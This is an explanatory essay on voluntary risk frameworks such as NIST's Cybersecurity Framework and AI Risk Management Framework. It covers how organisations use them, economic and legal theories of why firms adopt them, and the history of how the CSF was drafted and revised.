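# Voluntary risk frameworks built by consensus: what carries over from cybersecurity to AI

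## What voluntary risk frameworks are and who writes them

A voluntary risk framework is a published structure for finding, ranking and treating risks. No law requires anyone to follow it. Two of the best known come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance but cannot regulate companies. NIST released its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) in 2014 and its Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in 2023. It developed both through public workshops and rounds of comment, and publishes them for free. Organisations use them to decide which safeguards to pay for first, and to explain those decisions to managers, customers and regulators.

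### How an organisation uses one

The Biological Sciences Division of the University of Chicago has more than 5,000 faculty and staff in 23 departments, which hired their own computer staff. Safeguards varied between departments, and some of the work overlapped. The division also had to satisfy several outside authorities under the health privacy law HIPAA, the federal cloud-security programme FedRAMP and the terms of individual research grants. It chose the CSF so that it could give all of them the same description of its security.

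NIST's *Success Story* about the division, published in 2018, describes four stages of work. A team of staff and consultants reviewed existing policies and recorded the division's current position. They then assessed the risks in every department, used the results to set a target, and drew up a prioritised roadmap of projects to close the gap. They scored each gap from 0 ("Not Started") to 4 ("Fully Achieved") and gave departments a tool for scoring themselves. Under NIST's *Success Stories* guidance, both NIST and the featured organisation approve every word before publication. The Chicago story is therefore good evidence of how people use the CSF but poor evidence that it helps. It also contains no figures on security incidents before or after the work.

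The list of outcomes the Chicago team measured the division against has three levels. The current version, 2.0, has six broad functions at the top, which divide into 22 categories of related outcomes and then into 106 subcategories that name specific outcomes (NIST, 2024). For example, the function Protect includes the category Platform Security, which concerns hardware and software. The first subcategory there, PR.PS-01, reads "Configuration management practices are established and applied". Configuration means the settings on an organisation's machines and programs, and attackers exploit weak settings.

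A profile selects and ranks these outcomes for one organisation, sector or technology. Organisations usually write a current profile and a target profile, then compare them. In a quick-start guide to profiles, NIST (2024) gives an example row for PR.PS-01. The fictional organisation has a written configuration policy, but staff follow it informally and nobody consistently checks whether systems match the approved settings. It rates itself 3 out of 5 and marks the outcome as high priority. Its target is for every division to keep a configuration plan, apply approved settings before any system goes live, and monitor for unexpected changes, with software opening a ticket whenever a system departs from the approved settings.

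Each goal in that row has a code beside it, such as CM-2 or CM-6. The codes refer to entries in NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a concrete safeguard, such as baseline settings (CM-2) or two-factor authentication. A pointer from a framework outcome to a control in an existing standard is called an informative reference. These references keep the framework short because the technical detail is in other documents, and NIST can update them online without reissuing the framework.

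An organisation can also assign itself a tier, which describes how rigorous its risk management is overall. The four tiers are Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. At the Partial tier, people handle risks case by case. At the Adaptive tier, executives set budgets according to current and predicted risk, and staff adjust their practices based on past incidents. NIST encourages an organisation to move to a higher tier when its risks or legal mandates are greater, or when the benefit justifies the cost, so not every organisation needs to aim for Adaptive.

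The CSF sets no passing score. Users choose which outcomes to pursue and how to rate themselves (NIST's guide offers percentages, colours and "high/medium/low" as alternatives to the five-point scale), and they can add or delete columns. One organisation's 3 out of 5 may therefore not match another's, and a company that truthfully reports using the CSF may have excellent security or very little.

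Some users want that latitude. According to NIST's account, Optic Cyber Solutions, a small security consultancy in Maryland, wanted a widely recognised framework that would not impose rigid controls. Its staff discussed the firm's weaknesses subcategory by subcategory, set a target, and then wrote a security policy under the CSF's headings. Optic also helps clients use the CSF, so it has a commercial reason to praise it.

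### Frameworks, certifiable standards, control lists and regulations

People often use these terms loosely, and the differences matter for any claim about whether an organisation "complies". Configuration is a convenient test case.

Under the CSF, an organisation decides whether PR.PS-01 belongs in its target and how to reach it. Circular A-119, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2016), distinguishes performance standards, which state required results and leave the method open, from prescriptive standards, which may also specify materials or methods. The CSF is looser than either because it requires no results. NIST issues no certificate for the CSF or the AI RMF.

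ISO/IEC 27001 is a certifiable standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It sets requirements for an information-security management system, meaning the way an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects its failures. An annex lists 93 controls, such as configuration management, and an organisation that leaves one out must justify the omission in a written "statement of applicability". An independent auditor then checks the whole system and can refuse the certificate, which normally lasts three years with a check visit each year. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same design to organisations that develop, provide or use AI, and adds an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals and society. A certificate under either standard covers how an organisation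 manages these risks, and does not show that a particular network is secure or a particular AI model is safe.

Britain's Cyber Essentials is a control list. The government page for the *Cyber Essentials scheme* describes it as a set of "standard technical controls" for organisations of any size. The five controls are firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and protection against malicious software. For secure configuration, a firm must take steps such as changing default passwords and removing software it does not need, whether or not it considers configuration a priority. The scheme has awarded more than 215,000 certificates. A list like this is easy to check, but it makes little allowance for an organisation whose worst risks fall outside those controls.

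A regulation is legally binding. HIPAA's security rule requires American hospitals to safeguard electronic patient records, and the government can fine those that do not. The Chicago division had to comply with HIPAA, but its use of the CSF was voluntary.

A framework issued as voluntary may not be optional for every organisation that uses it. A current Cyber Essentials certificate allows a company to bid for British government contracts that involve financial or personal data, so for some firms the scheme is a condition of doing business. NIST notes that organisations may adopt the CSF "voluntarily and through governmental policies and mandates".

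### The two NIST frameworks

NIST first wrote the CSF for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, and until 2024 it was titled *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*. Version 1.1 followed in 2018. Version 2.0, published on 26 February 2024, is meant to help organisations of every size and sector understand, assess, prioritise and communicate cybersecurity risks. Its six functions are Govern (strategy, roles, policy and the oversight of suppliers), Identify (knowing what equipment, data and suppliers the organisation has, and what threatens them), Protect (safeguards such as access control, training and backups), Detect (finding attacks), Respond (containing them) and Recover (restoring what they damaged). Version 2.0 added Govern, which NIST draws at the centre of a wheel because governance decisions shape the other five functions.

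NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023, after Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It is meant for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. It has four functions: Govern (building the policies and culture of risk management), Map (establishing the setting in which a system will work and the risks that arise there), Measure (assessing and tracking those risks) and Manage (ranking them and acting on them). Govern applies across the whole organisation, while an organisation can apply the other three to one system at a time. The framework covers harms to individuals, communities, society and the environment as well as to the organisation itself. In 2023 NIST saw no agreement on robust ways to measure AI risk, and it left each organisation to set its own tolerance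 for that risk.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists two later additions to the framework, a profile for generative AI published in July 2024 and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure published in April 2026. The framework's title may change in the next revision because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that the new term covers the same technologies and that agencies need not alter historical documents.

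### What "consensus" means

NIST describes the making of the AI RMF as "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative" on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page about public engagement. In American standards policy, "consensus" also has a formal meaning, which OMB defined in Circular A-119. The circular directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in purchasing and regulation, in place of standards the government writes for itself, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. To count, a standard has to come from a body whose process has five features. They are compared here with the process NIST followed for the AI RMF.

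| Feature | OMB's definition | NIST's process for the AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part without discrimination, under transparent procedures | Present: workshops, a request for information, two public drafts |
| Balance | A broad range of parties takes part and no single interest dominates decisions | Partial: NIST sought out companies, agencies, academics and non-profits, with no cap on any group's share |
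| Due process | Published procedures, notice, time to review drafts, sight of others' objections, impartial settling of conflicts | Partial: NIST published drafts and comments, and settled conflicts itself |
| Appeals | An impartial hearing for procedural complaints | Absent from NIST's description |
| Consensus | "General agreement, but not necessarily unanimity", after fair consideration of objections | NIST considered all suggestions, then decided the text without a vote |

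OMB's definition leaves room for judgement. Contreras (2019), in *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, observed that criteria such as openness, balance and appeals have no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply them differently. Some set numerical limits. Under the customary balance test of the American National Standards Institute, which accredits many US standards developers, no interest group may hold more than a third of the seats on a safety standards committee or a majority on any other committee (ANSI, 2021). NIST could not run such a test on the AI RMF because its process had contributors but no members, so there were no seats to count.

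Neither the AI RMF nor the CSF, which NIST wrote in much the same way, is a voluntary consensus standard in OMB's sense. They also fit awkwardly into the circular's other main category, the "government-unique standard", which private companies generally don't use unless an agency requires it. The closest match is a provision that lets an agency write its own standard, following the same process principles, when no suitable consensus standard exists. In this role, NIST both runs the discussion and writes the text.

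A convener like NIST can finish a framework even when contributors disagree. More than 240 organisations contributed to the AI RMF over 18 months, according to the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, and none of them could block it. But a contributor who loses an argument can only raise it again in the next round of comments, and nobody outside NIST can tell how widely the others agreed with the result. Whoever directs the agency can also change the text. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF, according to the notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* page, and a revised version is in progress. A committee working under OMB's definition would have had to reach general agreement on those deletions, and anyone who thought the procedure unfair could have appealed.

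Formal consensus does not necessarily produce better frameworks, since a balanced committee can agree on something useless and an agency that listens well can write something good. Whether NIST's method works depends partly on how it writes its frameworks and whose comments change them. It also depends on when organisations adopt them, and whether those that do suffer less harm than they otherwise would have. For AI, another question is how much of the cybersecurity experience carries over to a field where, by NIST's own account, the basic measurements were still in dispute when its AI framework came out.

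## Why organisations follow rules that nobody enforces: the theory

Using a voluntary framework takes money and staff time, and NIST could not have penalised the University of Chicago division for skipping the work. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have offered four main reasons why organisations use such frameworks anyway. A shared vocabulary saves work. Membership of a respected scheme improves an organisation's reputation. Following a well-known framework helps a firm defend itself in court. Voluntary action may also persuade a government not to legislate.

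One firm can have all these motives, but they lead to different expectations about who adopts a framework and whether anyone is safer afterwards. Knowing what a firm would spend on security if no framework existed helps in comparing the motives.

### What a firm spends on its own

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built a simple model of that choice. A firm holds some information, such as a customer list. If someone attacks, the attack succeeds with probability v (the vulnerability), and the breach costs L. The firm can spend an amount z on extra security. Each further dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. In the simplest version, spending z cuts the probability from v to

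v / (az + 1)

where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. The firm wants the lowest total of spending and expected loss, which is z + vL/(az + 1). It should keep spending until the next dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, and that happens at

z = (√(avL) − 1) / a

The first dollar saves avL dollars. If that comes to a dollar or less, the firm should spend nothing.

Suppose a hypothetical firm has v = 0.6 and L = $10 million, with z measured in millions of dollars, a = 1, and an attack certain. Without extra security, its expected loss is $6 million. It does best to spend √6 − 1, or about $1.45 million, which lowers the probability of a breach to 24%.

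Now suppose the firm bears only 15% of the loss. The rest falls on customers whose data the thieves use and on other companies the attackers reach through the firm's network. The firm's own L is then $1.5 million. Its first dollar of security spending would save it only 90 cents, so it spends nothing.

A shared framework could help by raising a, the effect of each dollar spent on safeguards. Staff who would have spent months working out which safeguards matter can start from a list that others have already argued over. Suppose this doubles a to 2. The first dollar now saves the firm $1.80, and the firm spends about $0.17 million. The best level of spending for society, counting everyone's losses, is about $1.23 million.

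| Case | Spending ($m) | Probability of a breach | Expected loss to everyone ($m) | Spending plus loss ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No framework, firm bears 15% | 0 | 60% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Framework, firm bears 15% | 0.17 | 45% | 4.47 | 4.64 |
| No framework, firm bears everything | 1.45 | 24% | 2.45 | 3.90 |
| Framework, firm bears everything | 1.23 | 17% | 1.73 | 2.96 |

In this example, the framework cuts the total cost from $6.00 million to $4.64 million, but the firm still spends only about a seventh of what it should. The framework lowers the cost of care without making the firm pay for harm to others. Making the firm pay for the whole loss, with no framework, would help more. A firm that bore only 5% of the loss would spend nothing with or without the framework.

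When a doubles, the socially optimal level of spending also falls, from $1.45 million to $1.23 million, because each dollar achieves more. A large security budget is therefore weak evidence of good security.

Gordon and Loeb assumed that extra security has no fixed cost, which matters for frameworks. The firm that bears 15% gains only about $58,000 from using the framework, after paying for its safeguards. If learning the framework and running the first assessment cost more than that, the firm will not start, even though the combined gain to everyone would be about $1.36 million. This is an argument for free guidance and templates.

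The model has other limits. It covers one period and one threat, and Gordon and Loeb admitted that no simple procedure exists for estimating the probabilities. Their best-known result is that, for two broad families of curves, the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. (For the curve used here, the ceiling is 25%.) The University of Maryland's business school still offers the 37% figure to executives as a benchmark (Maryland Smith, 2026), but Gordon and Loeb left open whether it holds for every reasonable curve. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) makes the attacks more realistic by letting them arrive in bursts over time.

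Gordon and Loeb found that, in one example where very weak systems are very expensive to repair and the loss is $400,000, a firm should spend only if its vulnerability (v) is between roughly 10% and 70%. An organisation that compares its current and target CSF profiles and puts its money into the widest gap may therefore waste it, because the size of the gap doesn't show how much each dollar would reduce the expected loss. *Integrating cost–benefit analysis into the NIST Cybersecurity Framework via the Gordon–Loeb Model* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2020) proposed adding that calculation to the CSF.

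The model's most important limit for AI is the size of loss it can handle. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets, because the model assumes a firm that weighs only average outcomes, and that assumption fits those cases poorly. The AI RMF covers harm to communities and society, so the model may leave out some of the harms that matter most.

### Coordination

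Five companies that each describe security in their own terms need ten translation tables to compare themselves, one for each pair. With a common vocabulary they need five, one for each company. Twenty companies need 190 tables without a common vocabulary and 20 with one. Each user saves more work as more of its partners adopt the framework, so it can spread without anyone enforcing it. The Chicago division chose the CSF largely for this reason.

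If coordination drives adoption, uptake should be slow while few partners use the framework and speed up as more of them do. It should also cluster by industry and supply chain.

Organisations can reach a common vocabulary in several ways. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) compares firms choosing separately, negotiating in a consensus body, following a leader, and using converters between rival systems. NIST's method borrows from most of these. NIST consults as a consensus body would, but then publishes its own text for others to follow. Its informative references work rather like converters, since a company that already uses another standard can use them to translate its controls into the CSF's terms.

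Firms that agree on one vocabulary may find it hard to replace, even if it is poor. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) showed that an industry can get stuck with an inferior standard, even when a better one is available, if firms are unsure whether the others will switch and so hesitate to move alone. They called this "excess inertia", and found that it doesn't occur when the firms want the same thing and know everything relevant about each other. NIST released the AI RMF while researchers still disagreed about how to measure AI risk, so its early categories could stay in use after the reasons for choosing them no longer hold.

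Firms can use a common vocabulary to describe weak security as easily as strong security. Coordination explains why they adopt the framework, but it gives little reason to expect fewer breaches.

Coordination on protection itself would be more valuable. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) begins with the example of an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but still carries bags transferred from airlines that do not. When firms are alike, there is a wide range of costs and risks in which two outcomes are stable, one where everyone invests in protection and one where no one does. In some situations, a firm's incentive to invest shrinks towards zero as the number of unprotected firms grows. A framework might move a group from no protection to full protection, but only if each firm can believe that the others are protecting themselves, and a company's statement that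 it "uses the CSF" is weak evidence of that.

### Clubs

Economists use "club" for a group that shares something it can withhold from outsiders, as members of a golf club share a course. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, a review of voluntary environmental programmes, applied the idea to reputation. Some firms would pollute less if customers, investors or regulators rewarded them for it, and some customers would like to reward them. But customers cannot tell careful firms from careless ones because they cannot see inside factories. A programme with a trusted name gives its members a signal that non-members may not use, and one member's use of it does not leave less for the others.

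Membership is a useful signal only if members follow the rules. A firm that joins and then ignores them benefits from the programme's reputation while damaging it for everyone else, which Prakash and Potoski call shirking in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*. Outside audits, public disclosure or sanctions can discourage shirking. Stricter rules make each member do more but put many firms off joining. A larger membership makes the programme better known, but if every firm joins, membership no longer identifies the good ones.

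Certification under ISO/IEC 27001 fits club theory well, since an auditor can refuse the certificate. The CSF and the AI RMF do not fit it, because they have no members and any company can claim to use them. If the theory is right, that claim should bring a company little benefit unless someone else checks it, such as a customer who asks for evidence.

Green (2015) described such schemes better in *The strength of weakness*, a paper on climate policy. Green used the term "pseudo-clubs" for initiatives with fluid membership and only small benefits that outsiders cannot share. They can attract many members because joining is easy and sanctions are minimal, and they can do useful technical work, such as settling how to measure greenhouse gas emissions. On this view, we would expect many organisations to use the CSF but follow it loosely. The CSF also does less to standardise measurement than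 Green's examples, because each organisation picks its own scoring scale.

Potoski and Prakash also noted that outsiders may fear a programme's sponsor will quietly weaken the rules once the name is established, while firms may fear it will tighten them after they have invested. This problem affects the AI RMF more than the CSF. A sponsor can reassure both groups by limiting its own power to change the rules. ISO, for example, requires approval from two-thirds of the members that took part in developing a standard and three-quarters of all voting members. NIST had no such rule to cite when the White House asked for deletions from the AI RMF.

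The main objection to club theory is that firms may never be rewarded for joining. Customers who like the idea of a responsible supplier may leave it to other customers to pay extra. Investors may punish firms that stay out without rewarding those that join, which makes membership another business cost. Nash's *Government Clubs* found that the government programmes with the largest regulatory benefits tend to have the fewest members, and attributed this partly to how agencies design the programmes.

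Some sociologists doubt that firms need policing, and expect them to learn good practice from their peers and follow it because it has become normal. Others think many firms break the rules because they lack staff or knowledge, which is plausible for small firms. If so, training would help more than an audit, which would only record the failure.

Tests of the theory have so far come mostly from environmental programmes. For example, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash's study of about 3,700 American facilities, linked joining the ISO 14001 environmental standard to better compliance with the law. Such comparisons need care because of selection effects: a credible programme tends to attract firms that were already doing well, and researchers can mistake that existing difference for a result of adoption.

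### Legal protection

American courts have used negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness, to hold companies responsible for cyber attacks. According to *Toward a Global Cybersecurity Standard of Care*, the decisions have been haphazard, partly because of confusion over what good practice is. A widely known framework could settle that question, and companies might then follow it so they can later show they took care. Shackelford, Russell and Haut reported in *Bottoms Up* that, soon after the CSF came out, advisers were telling some companies to treat it as the standard for due diligence.

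The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), the work of a group of American lawyers and judges, proposes a formula for what "reasonable" means. It adapts a famous rule from Judge Learned Hand. Security is unreasonable if

B2 − B1 < (P × H)1 − (P × H)2

where B is the burden of the safeguards, P the probability of harm and H its size. The number 1 marks the safeguards the firm had, and 2 marks the better ones it could have had. Harm to everyone counts. In the worked example without a framework, spending $1.45 million instead of nothing would reduce expected harm by $3.55 million, so the firm that spends nothing fails the test.

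Liability therefore addresses the part of the problem that a framework does not. Suppose courts made the firm pay for the whole loss unless it had spent $1.45 million. With the same numbers, the firm would choose to meet that standard as long as victims of careless firms recovered their losses in more than about one breach in five. The threat of liability would work even if most victims went uncompensated, provided that judges knew where to set the standard.

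A framework gives only limited help in deciding whether a firm took reasonable care. The Sedona Conference noted that most frameworks, including the CSF, do not set out how to decide what is reasonable. Breaking an industry custom weighs heavily against a firm, because the firm then has to justify itself, but following the custom counts for less, because the whole industry may have lagged behind. If a court accepted any use of the CSF as reasonable care, it would destroy the incentive to take care, because a firm could set itself an undemanding target profile and do no more. Some American states have passed safe-harbour laws, which protect a firm from some liability if it follows a named framework, and these laws carry the same danger if they require too little.

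Using a framework can also create evidence against the firm. An organisation that records a gap, marks it as high priority and then fails to close it has shown that it could foresee the harm. Mayer Brown's *What the NIST Cybersecurity Framework Might Mean for Class Actions* told companies to prepare for attempts to "elevate the framework into liability standards". Companies that fear this might use the CSF without writing much down, which would defeat part of its purpose.

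The legal motive also depends on victims being able to sue. Rustad and Koenig, in *Extending Learned Hand's Negligence Formula to Information Security Breaches*, thought the barriers insurmountable at the time, because courts had recognised no duty to secure data and required a present injury. That has changed in some places. In 2018 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center had a duty to safeguard data it had required its employees to provide. Where courts still turn victims away, the threat of such lawsuits gives organisations little reason to follow a framework.

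### The threat of regulation

Firms may also cooperate because they expect a law if they don't. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluter who can reach a voluntary agreement under the threat of legislation. An agreement can benefit both, since the firm gets flexibility and the regulator saves on administration.

The less likely a law is, the less a firm should spend voluntarily to prevent it. A law that forced the firm that bears 15% of the loss and has no framework to spend $1.45 million would leave it about $0.92 million worse off. If the firm thinks the law has an even chance of passing unless it acts, it should accept voluntary spending of up to about $0.88 million. If the chance is one in ten, it should stop at about $0.30 million. In this example, the firm volunteers as much as the law would demand only if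 the law is otherwise certain to pass. A voluntary scheme that achieves more per dollar could narrow that gap.

*Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) reviews the theory and evidence, and cites several scholars who think voluntary schemes work best when backed by a strong threat of regulation. The threat usually applies to a whole industry, so each firm would like the others to make the effort. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) finds that a scheme can survive this free-riding, because a smaller group of firms can still have reason to take part. But if the firms that stay out are the careless ones, most of the risk remains.

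Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, raised the more basic doubt that governments may choose voluntary programmes because opposition has already defeated anything stronger, which leaves no threat of regulation. The CSF's origin gives some support to this, since Shackelford and colleagues described President Obama's 2013 order for the framework as a response to inaction in Congress. Even when a threat exists and a voluntary programme succeeds in averting it, a firm has less reason to keep spending once the government has shelved its bill. The theory also cannot explain every scheme, since, as Potoski and Prakash pointed out, campaign groups with no wish to prevent regulation set up voluntary programmes too.

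### Conditions that evidence can test

If these theories are right, adoption should be more common under the following conditions:

1. Many of an organisation's customers, suppliers and regulators already use the framework. If isolated firms adopt it just as readily, coordination is not the main motive.
2. Starting is cheap relative to the organisation's size. Small firms should lag, and free templates should help them most.
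3. Outsiders can check whether an organisation uses the framework, and treat it better if it does.
4. Victims can sue successfully, and judges or lawmakers give weight to the framework. Adoption should rise after they begin to do so.
5. A binding law looks likely. Adoption should slow when the bill dies.

Adoption should reduce harm under these conditions:

1. The organisation does things that it would not have done otherwise. Testing this means comparing adopters with similar non-adopters, before and after adoption, so as to rule out a selection effect.
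2. Someone checks, and failure costs the organisation something. Schemes with audits, disclosure or sanctions should then do better than self-declared use, unless firms fail mainly for lack of skill.
3. The organisation bears a substantial part of the loss. The framework should do least about harms that fall almost entirely on outsiders.
4. Most of the organisations on a connected network adopt it, so that one firm's safeguards are not undone by its neighbours' neglect.
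5. The framework steers money to the safeguards that reduce expected loss most. If users simply close the widest gaps in their profiles, spending could rise with little change in the number of breaches.

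## How the Cybersecurity Framework was written and revised

NIST wrote the CSF largely in public. It posted letters from companies and campaigners, summaries of its workshops, and successive drafts, so a reader can follow a complaint from a letter into the final text or see where NIST dropped it. These documents are good evidence of how open the process was and whose comments changed the wording, but not of whether the framework works. NIST finished version 1.0 before anyone had used it, and the comments on later versions are mostly users' opinions, which cannot replace a count of security incidents.

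### The order of February 2013

The US Congress debated several large cybersecurity bills in 2011 and 2012 but passed none that covered critical infrastructure. *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) describes the disagreement. Supporters of new rules argued that the voluntary approach had not given enough protection and that regulation had worked in sectors such as electricity and finance. Opponents expected federal requirements to be costly and ineffective, and thought they might hold back innovation. After the bills failed, President Obama signed Executive Order 13636 on 12 February 2013.

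The order, published in the *Federal Register* as *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), required NIST to draw on voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices "to the fullest extent possible", hold an open public review, and consult other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA). The framework had to include guidance for measuring how well an organisation carried it out and methods for protecting privacy and civil liberties. NIST had 240 days to publish a preliminary version and one year to publish the final one.

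None of the major bills had proposed giving this job to NIST. NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1* attributes the choice to the agency's lack of regulatory power and its record of working with industry. The order gave no agency new powers, but it told agencies that already regulated critical infrastructure to compare their rules with the preliminary framework and to propose further action if those rules fell short. A company that ignored the drafting might therefore have had to follow the same text later as a regulation.

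### Twelve months of drafting

Two weeks after the order, NIST published a request for information with 33 questions about how organisations managed cyber risk and which standards they used. NIST counts "over 270" responses in its history of the framework. Its *Initial Analysis of Cybersecurity Framework RFI Responses* (2013) covers 243, leaving out spam and sales material. These responses ranged from a few sentences to more than 100 pages.

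NIST staff tagged passages by topic and counted how many responses touched on each. Of the 243 responses, 197 discussed risk-based approaches, 157 international operations, 144 metrics, 127 privacy and 81 the reuse of existing standards. These counts show little about what respondents wanted. For instance, NIST quoted one respondent under "flexibility" who rejected any "one size fits all" approach and another who warned that a framework that was too flexible might fail to protect infrastructure. The staff also listed "initial gaps", subjects on which the responses did not give NIST enough information to meet the order, including metrics and privacy.

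The first workshop, on 3 April, was an online broadcast. Participants met in Pittsburgh in May, where they told NIST what was working, where they needed more guidance and which topics the framework should avoid. NIST released an annotated outline on 1 July, and participants at a meeting in San Diego that month discussed what the categories, subcategories and informative references should contain. NIST released a full draft on 28 August. At the next workshop, near Dallas in September, participants asked for a clearer account of how the list of outcomes, the profiles and the tiers fitted together.

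They also asked NIST to express the framework's core as outcomes, as respondents had in the spring. One of those respondents wanted the framework to "establish desired outcomes" and point to global standards that might achieve them, instead of listing measures that everyone must apply. The published text does this. One of its first subcategories reads "Physical devices and systems within the organization are inventoried", and leaves the method to the organisation. Much of the looseness in the CSF therefore came from requests by the people who would use it.

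NIST issued the preliminary framework on 22 October, 12 days late, and a week later opened a 45-day comment period. NIST's *Update on the Development of the Cybersecurity Framework* (2014) reported 202 submissions containing nearly 2,500 comments. Many commenters wanted the text to stress throughout that the framework was voluntary. They disagreed on what it meant to "adopt" it, which has since made adopters harder to count. After a fifth workshop in North Carolina in November, NIST published version 1.0 on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order.

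### How the privacy text changed

The order required privacy methods, but few respondents could point to an established way of protecting privacy during security work. NIST drafted its own, which became Appendix B of its *Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework*. The appendix applied privacy principles to most parts of the framework, and its recommendations included collecting and storing less personal information. NIST had already softened the privacy standards by deleting every "should" between the August and October drafts, as a critic noted on Mondaq, a legal news site.

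Companies still objected. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, wrote that the method was unlikely to advance privacy or security, according to the law firm Hunton. The most influential letter was *Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework Comments* (2013) by Harriet Pearson, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells. She reported the views of representatives from the car, communications, finance, government-contracting and information-technology industries, who thought Appendix B too broad and too burdensome. They also objected to including the Fair Information Practice Principles, a set of privacy rules that federal agencies use, because companies had not agreed on how to apply them to cybersecurity.

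Pearson attached a replacement, about a page long, that dealt only with the privacy side effects of security work, such as monitoring a network or sharing information about attacks. An organisation following it would, for example, review its monitoring for privacy problems. The replacement covered personal information that the law already protected, plus anything the organisation chose to add.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, wanted more privacy protection. In its letter, EPIC (2013) praised the preliminary draft's controls against collecting too much personal information but complained that NIST had not adopted the group's recommendations.

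On 15 January 2014, NIST announced that Appendix B "did not generate sufficient support" and that it would use the alternative method, with some added context. It postponed further work on privacy to later versions and published a separate Privacy Framework in 2020.

What happened to Appendix B is better evidence of industry influence than EPIC's experience. Most of EPIC's six recommendations asked NIST to do things outside the text, such as urging Congress to put privacy protections into any new law. In the case of Appendix B, NIST had drafted the controls and a privacy group had praised them, but companies objected and NIST replaced them with a text that companies had written. The companies' best argument was that the order required NIST to rely on standards and practices that industry already accepted, and hardly any existed for privacy.

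### Measurement, which NIST never settled

The order also called for guidance on measuring performance, and 144 responses had discussed metrics. Version 1.0 offered the four tiers, from Partial to Adaptive. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged the framework "performance-based" in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) because an organisation could use the tiers to track its progress. That judgement was generous, because an organisation can reach the top tier without knowing whether it suffers fewer breaches.

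NIST's first draft of version 1.1, in January 2017, added a section called "Measuring and Demonstrating Cybersecurity". In the final text of April 2018, the section was called "Self-Assessing Cybersecurity Risk with the Framework". Under self-assessment, the firm judges its own security. Demonstrating security gives customers and regulators something to check, which is essential, according to the club theory in the previous section, if membership is to mean anything.

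In 2022 users were still asking for a way to measure implementation, but they disagreed on how to provide it. NIST summarised one theme of their comments as "Expand on (or, in contrast, remove) Tiers". Commenters were also split over whether to add guidance on maturity models, which rate how formal and well run an organisation's processes are. Version 2.0 kept the four tiers and still set no common scale.

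### The 2014 Act and the two revisions

When NIST was finishing version 1.0, it planned to act as "convener" only until a non-government organisation could take over, but the handover never happened. In December 2014 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which authorised NIST to keep supporting a voluntary set of standards for critical infrastructure and required GAO to review the work in a series of reports. The Act repeated the executive order's main requirements, giving a legal basis to an approach that had begun as a substitute for legislation.

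Before revising the framework, NIST had also begun asking users about their experience. It received 57 responses to an August 2014 request and held a sixth workshop in Florida that October. According to NIST (2014), participants broadly agreed that government and industry should do more to publicize the framework.

| Version | Opening request for information | Published | Time taken | Responses to the request |
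|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2013 | February 2014 | 12 months | 243, without spam and sales material |
| 1.1 | December 2015 | April 2018 | 28 months | 105 |
| 2.0 | February 2022 | February 2024 | 24 months | More than 130 |

The response counts are a rough guide at best, since a trade association may write on behalf of hundreds of companies. NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2018) credits eight public workshops held since 2013. Version 1.1 addressed two subjects that NIST had set aside in January 2014 for lack of agreement or time. It added a category on suppliers and expanded the access control category to cover authentication, which is how a system confirms who is using it.

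The largest change came in version 2.0, which added the Govern function. In version 1.0, governance was one of five categories under the Identify function. NIST's *Initial Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information (RFI)* (2022) sorted more than 4,000 recommendations into themes and found that commenters saw governance as important but proposed several ways to handle it. Some wanted to keep the framework's basic structure, and one response told NIST not to "materially change the Framework Core".

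NIST changed the structure anyway. It moved governance, risk strategy and suppliers into a sixth function, Govern, and organisations that had built profiles around the old five had to rearrange them. NIST may have wanted to match its Privacy Framework and AI RMF, which already had a Govern function, and many commenters had asked it to align its publications. It is unclear from the published comments which consideration mattered most. NIST had retreated on privacy when a draft lacked support, but on governance it chose among rival proposals. It could do so because it wrote the text itself and took no vote.

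### Who took part and who did not

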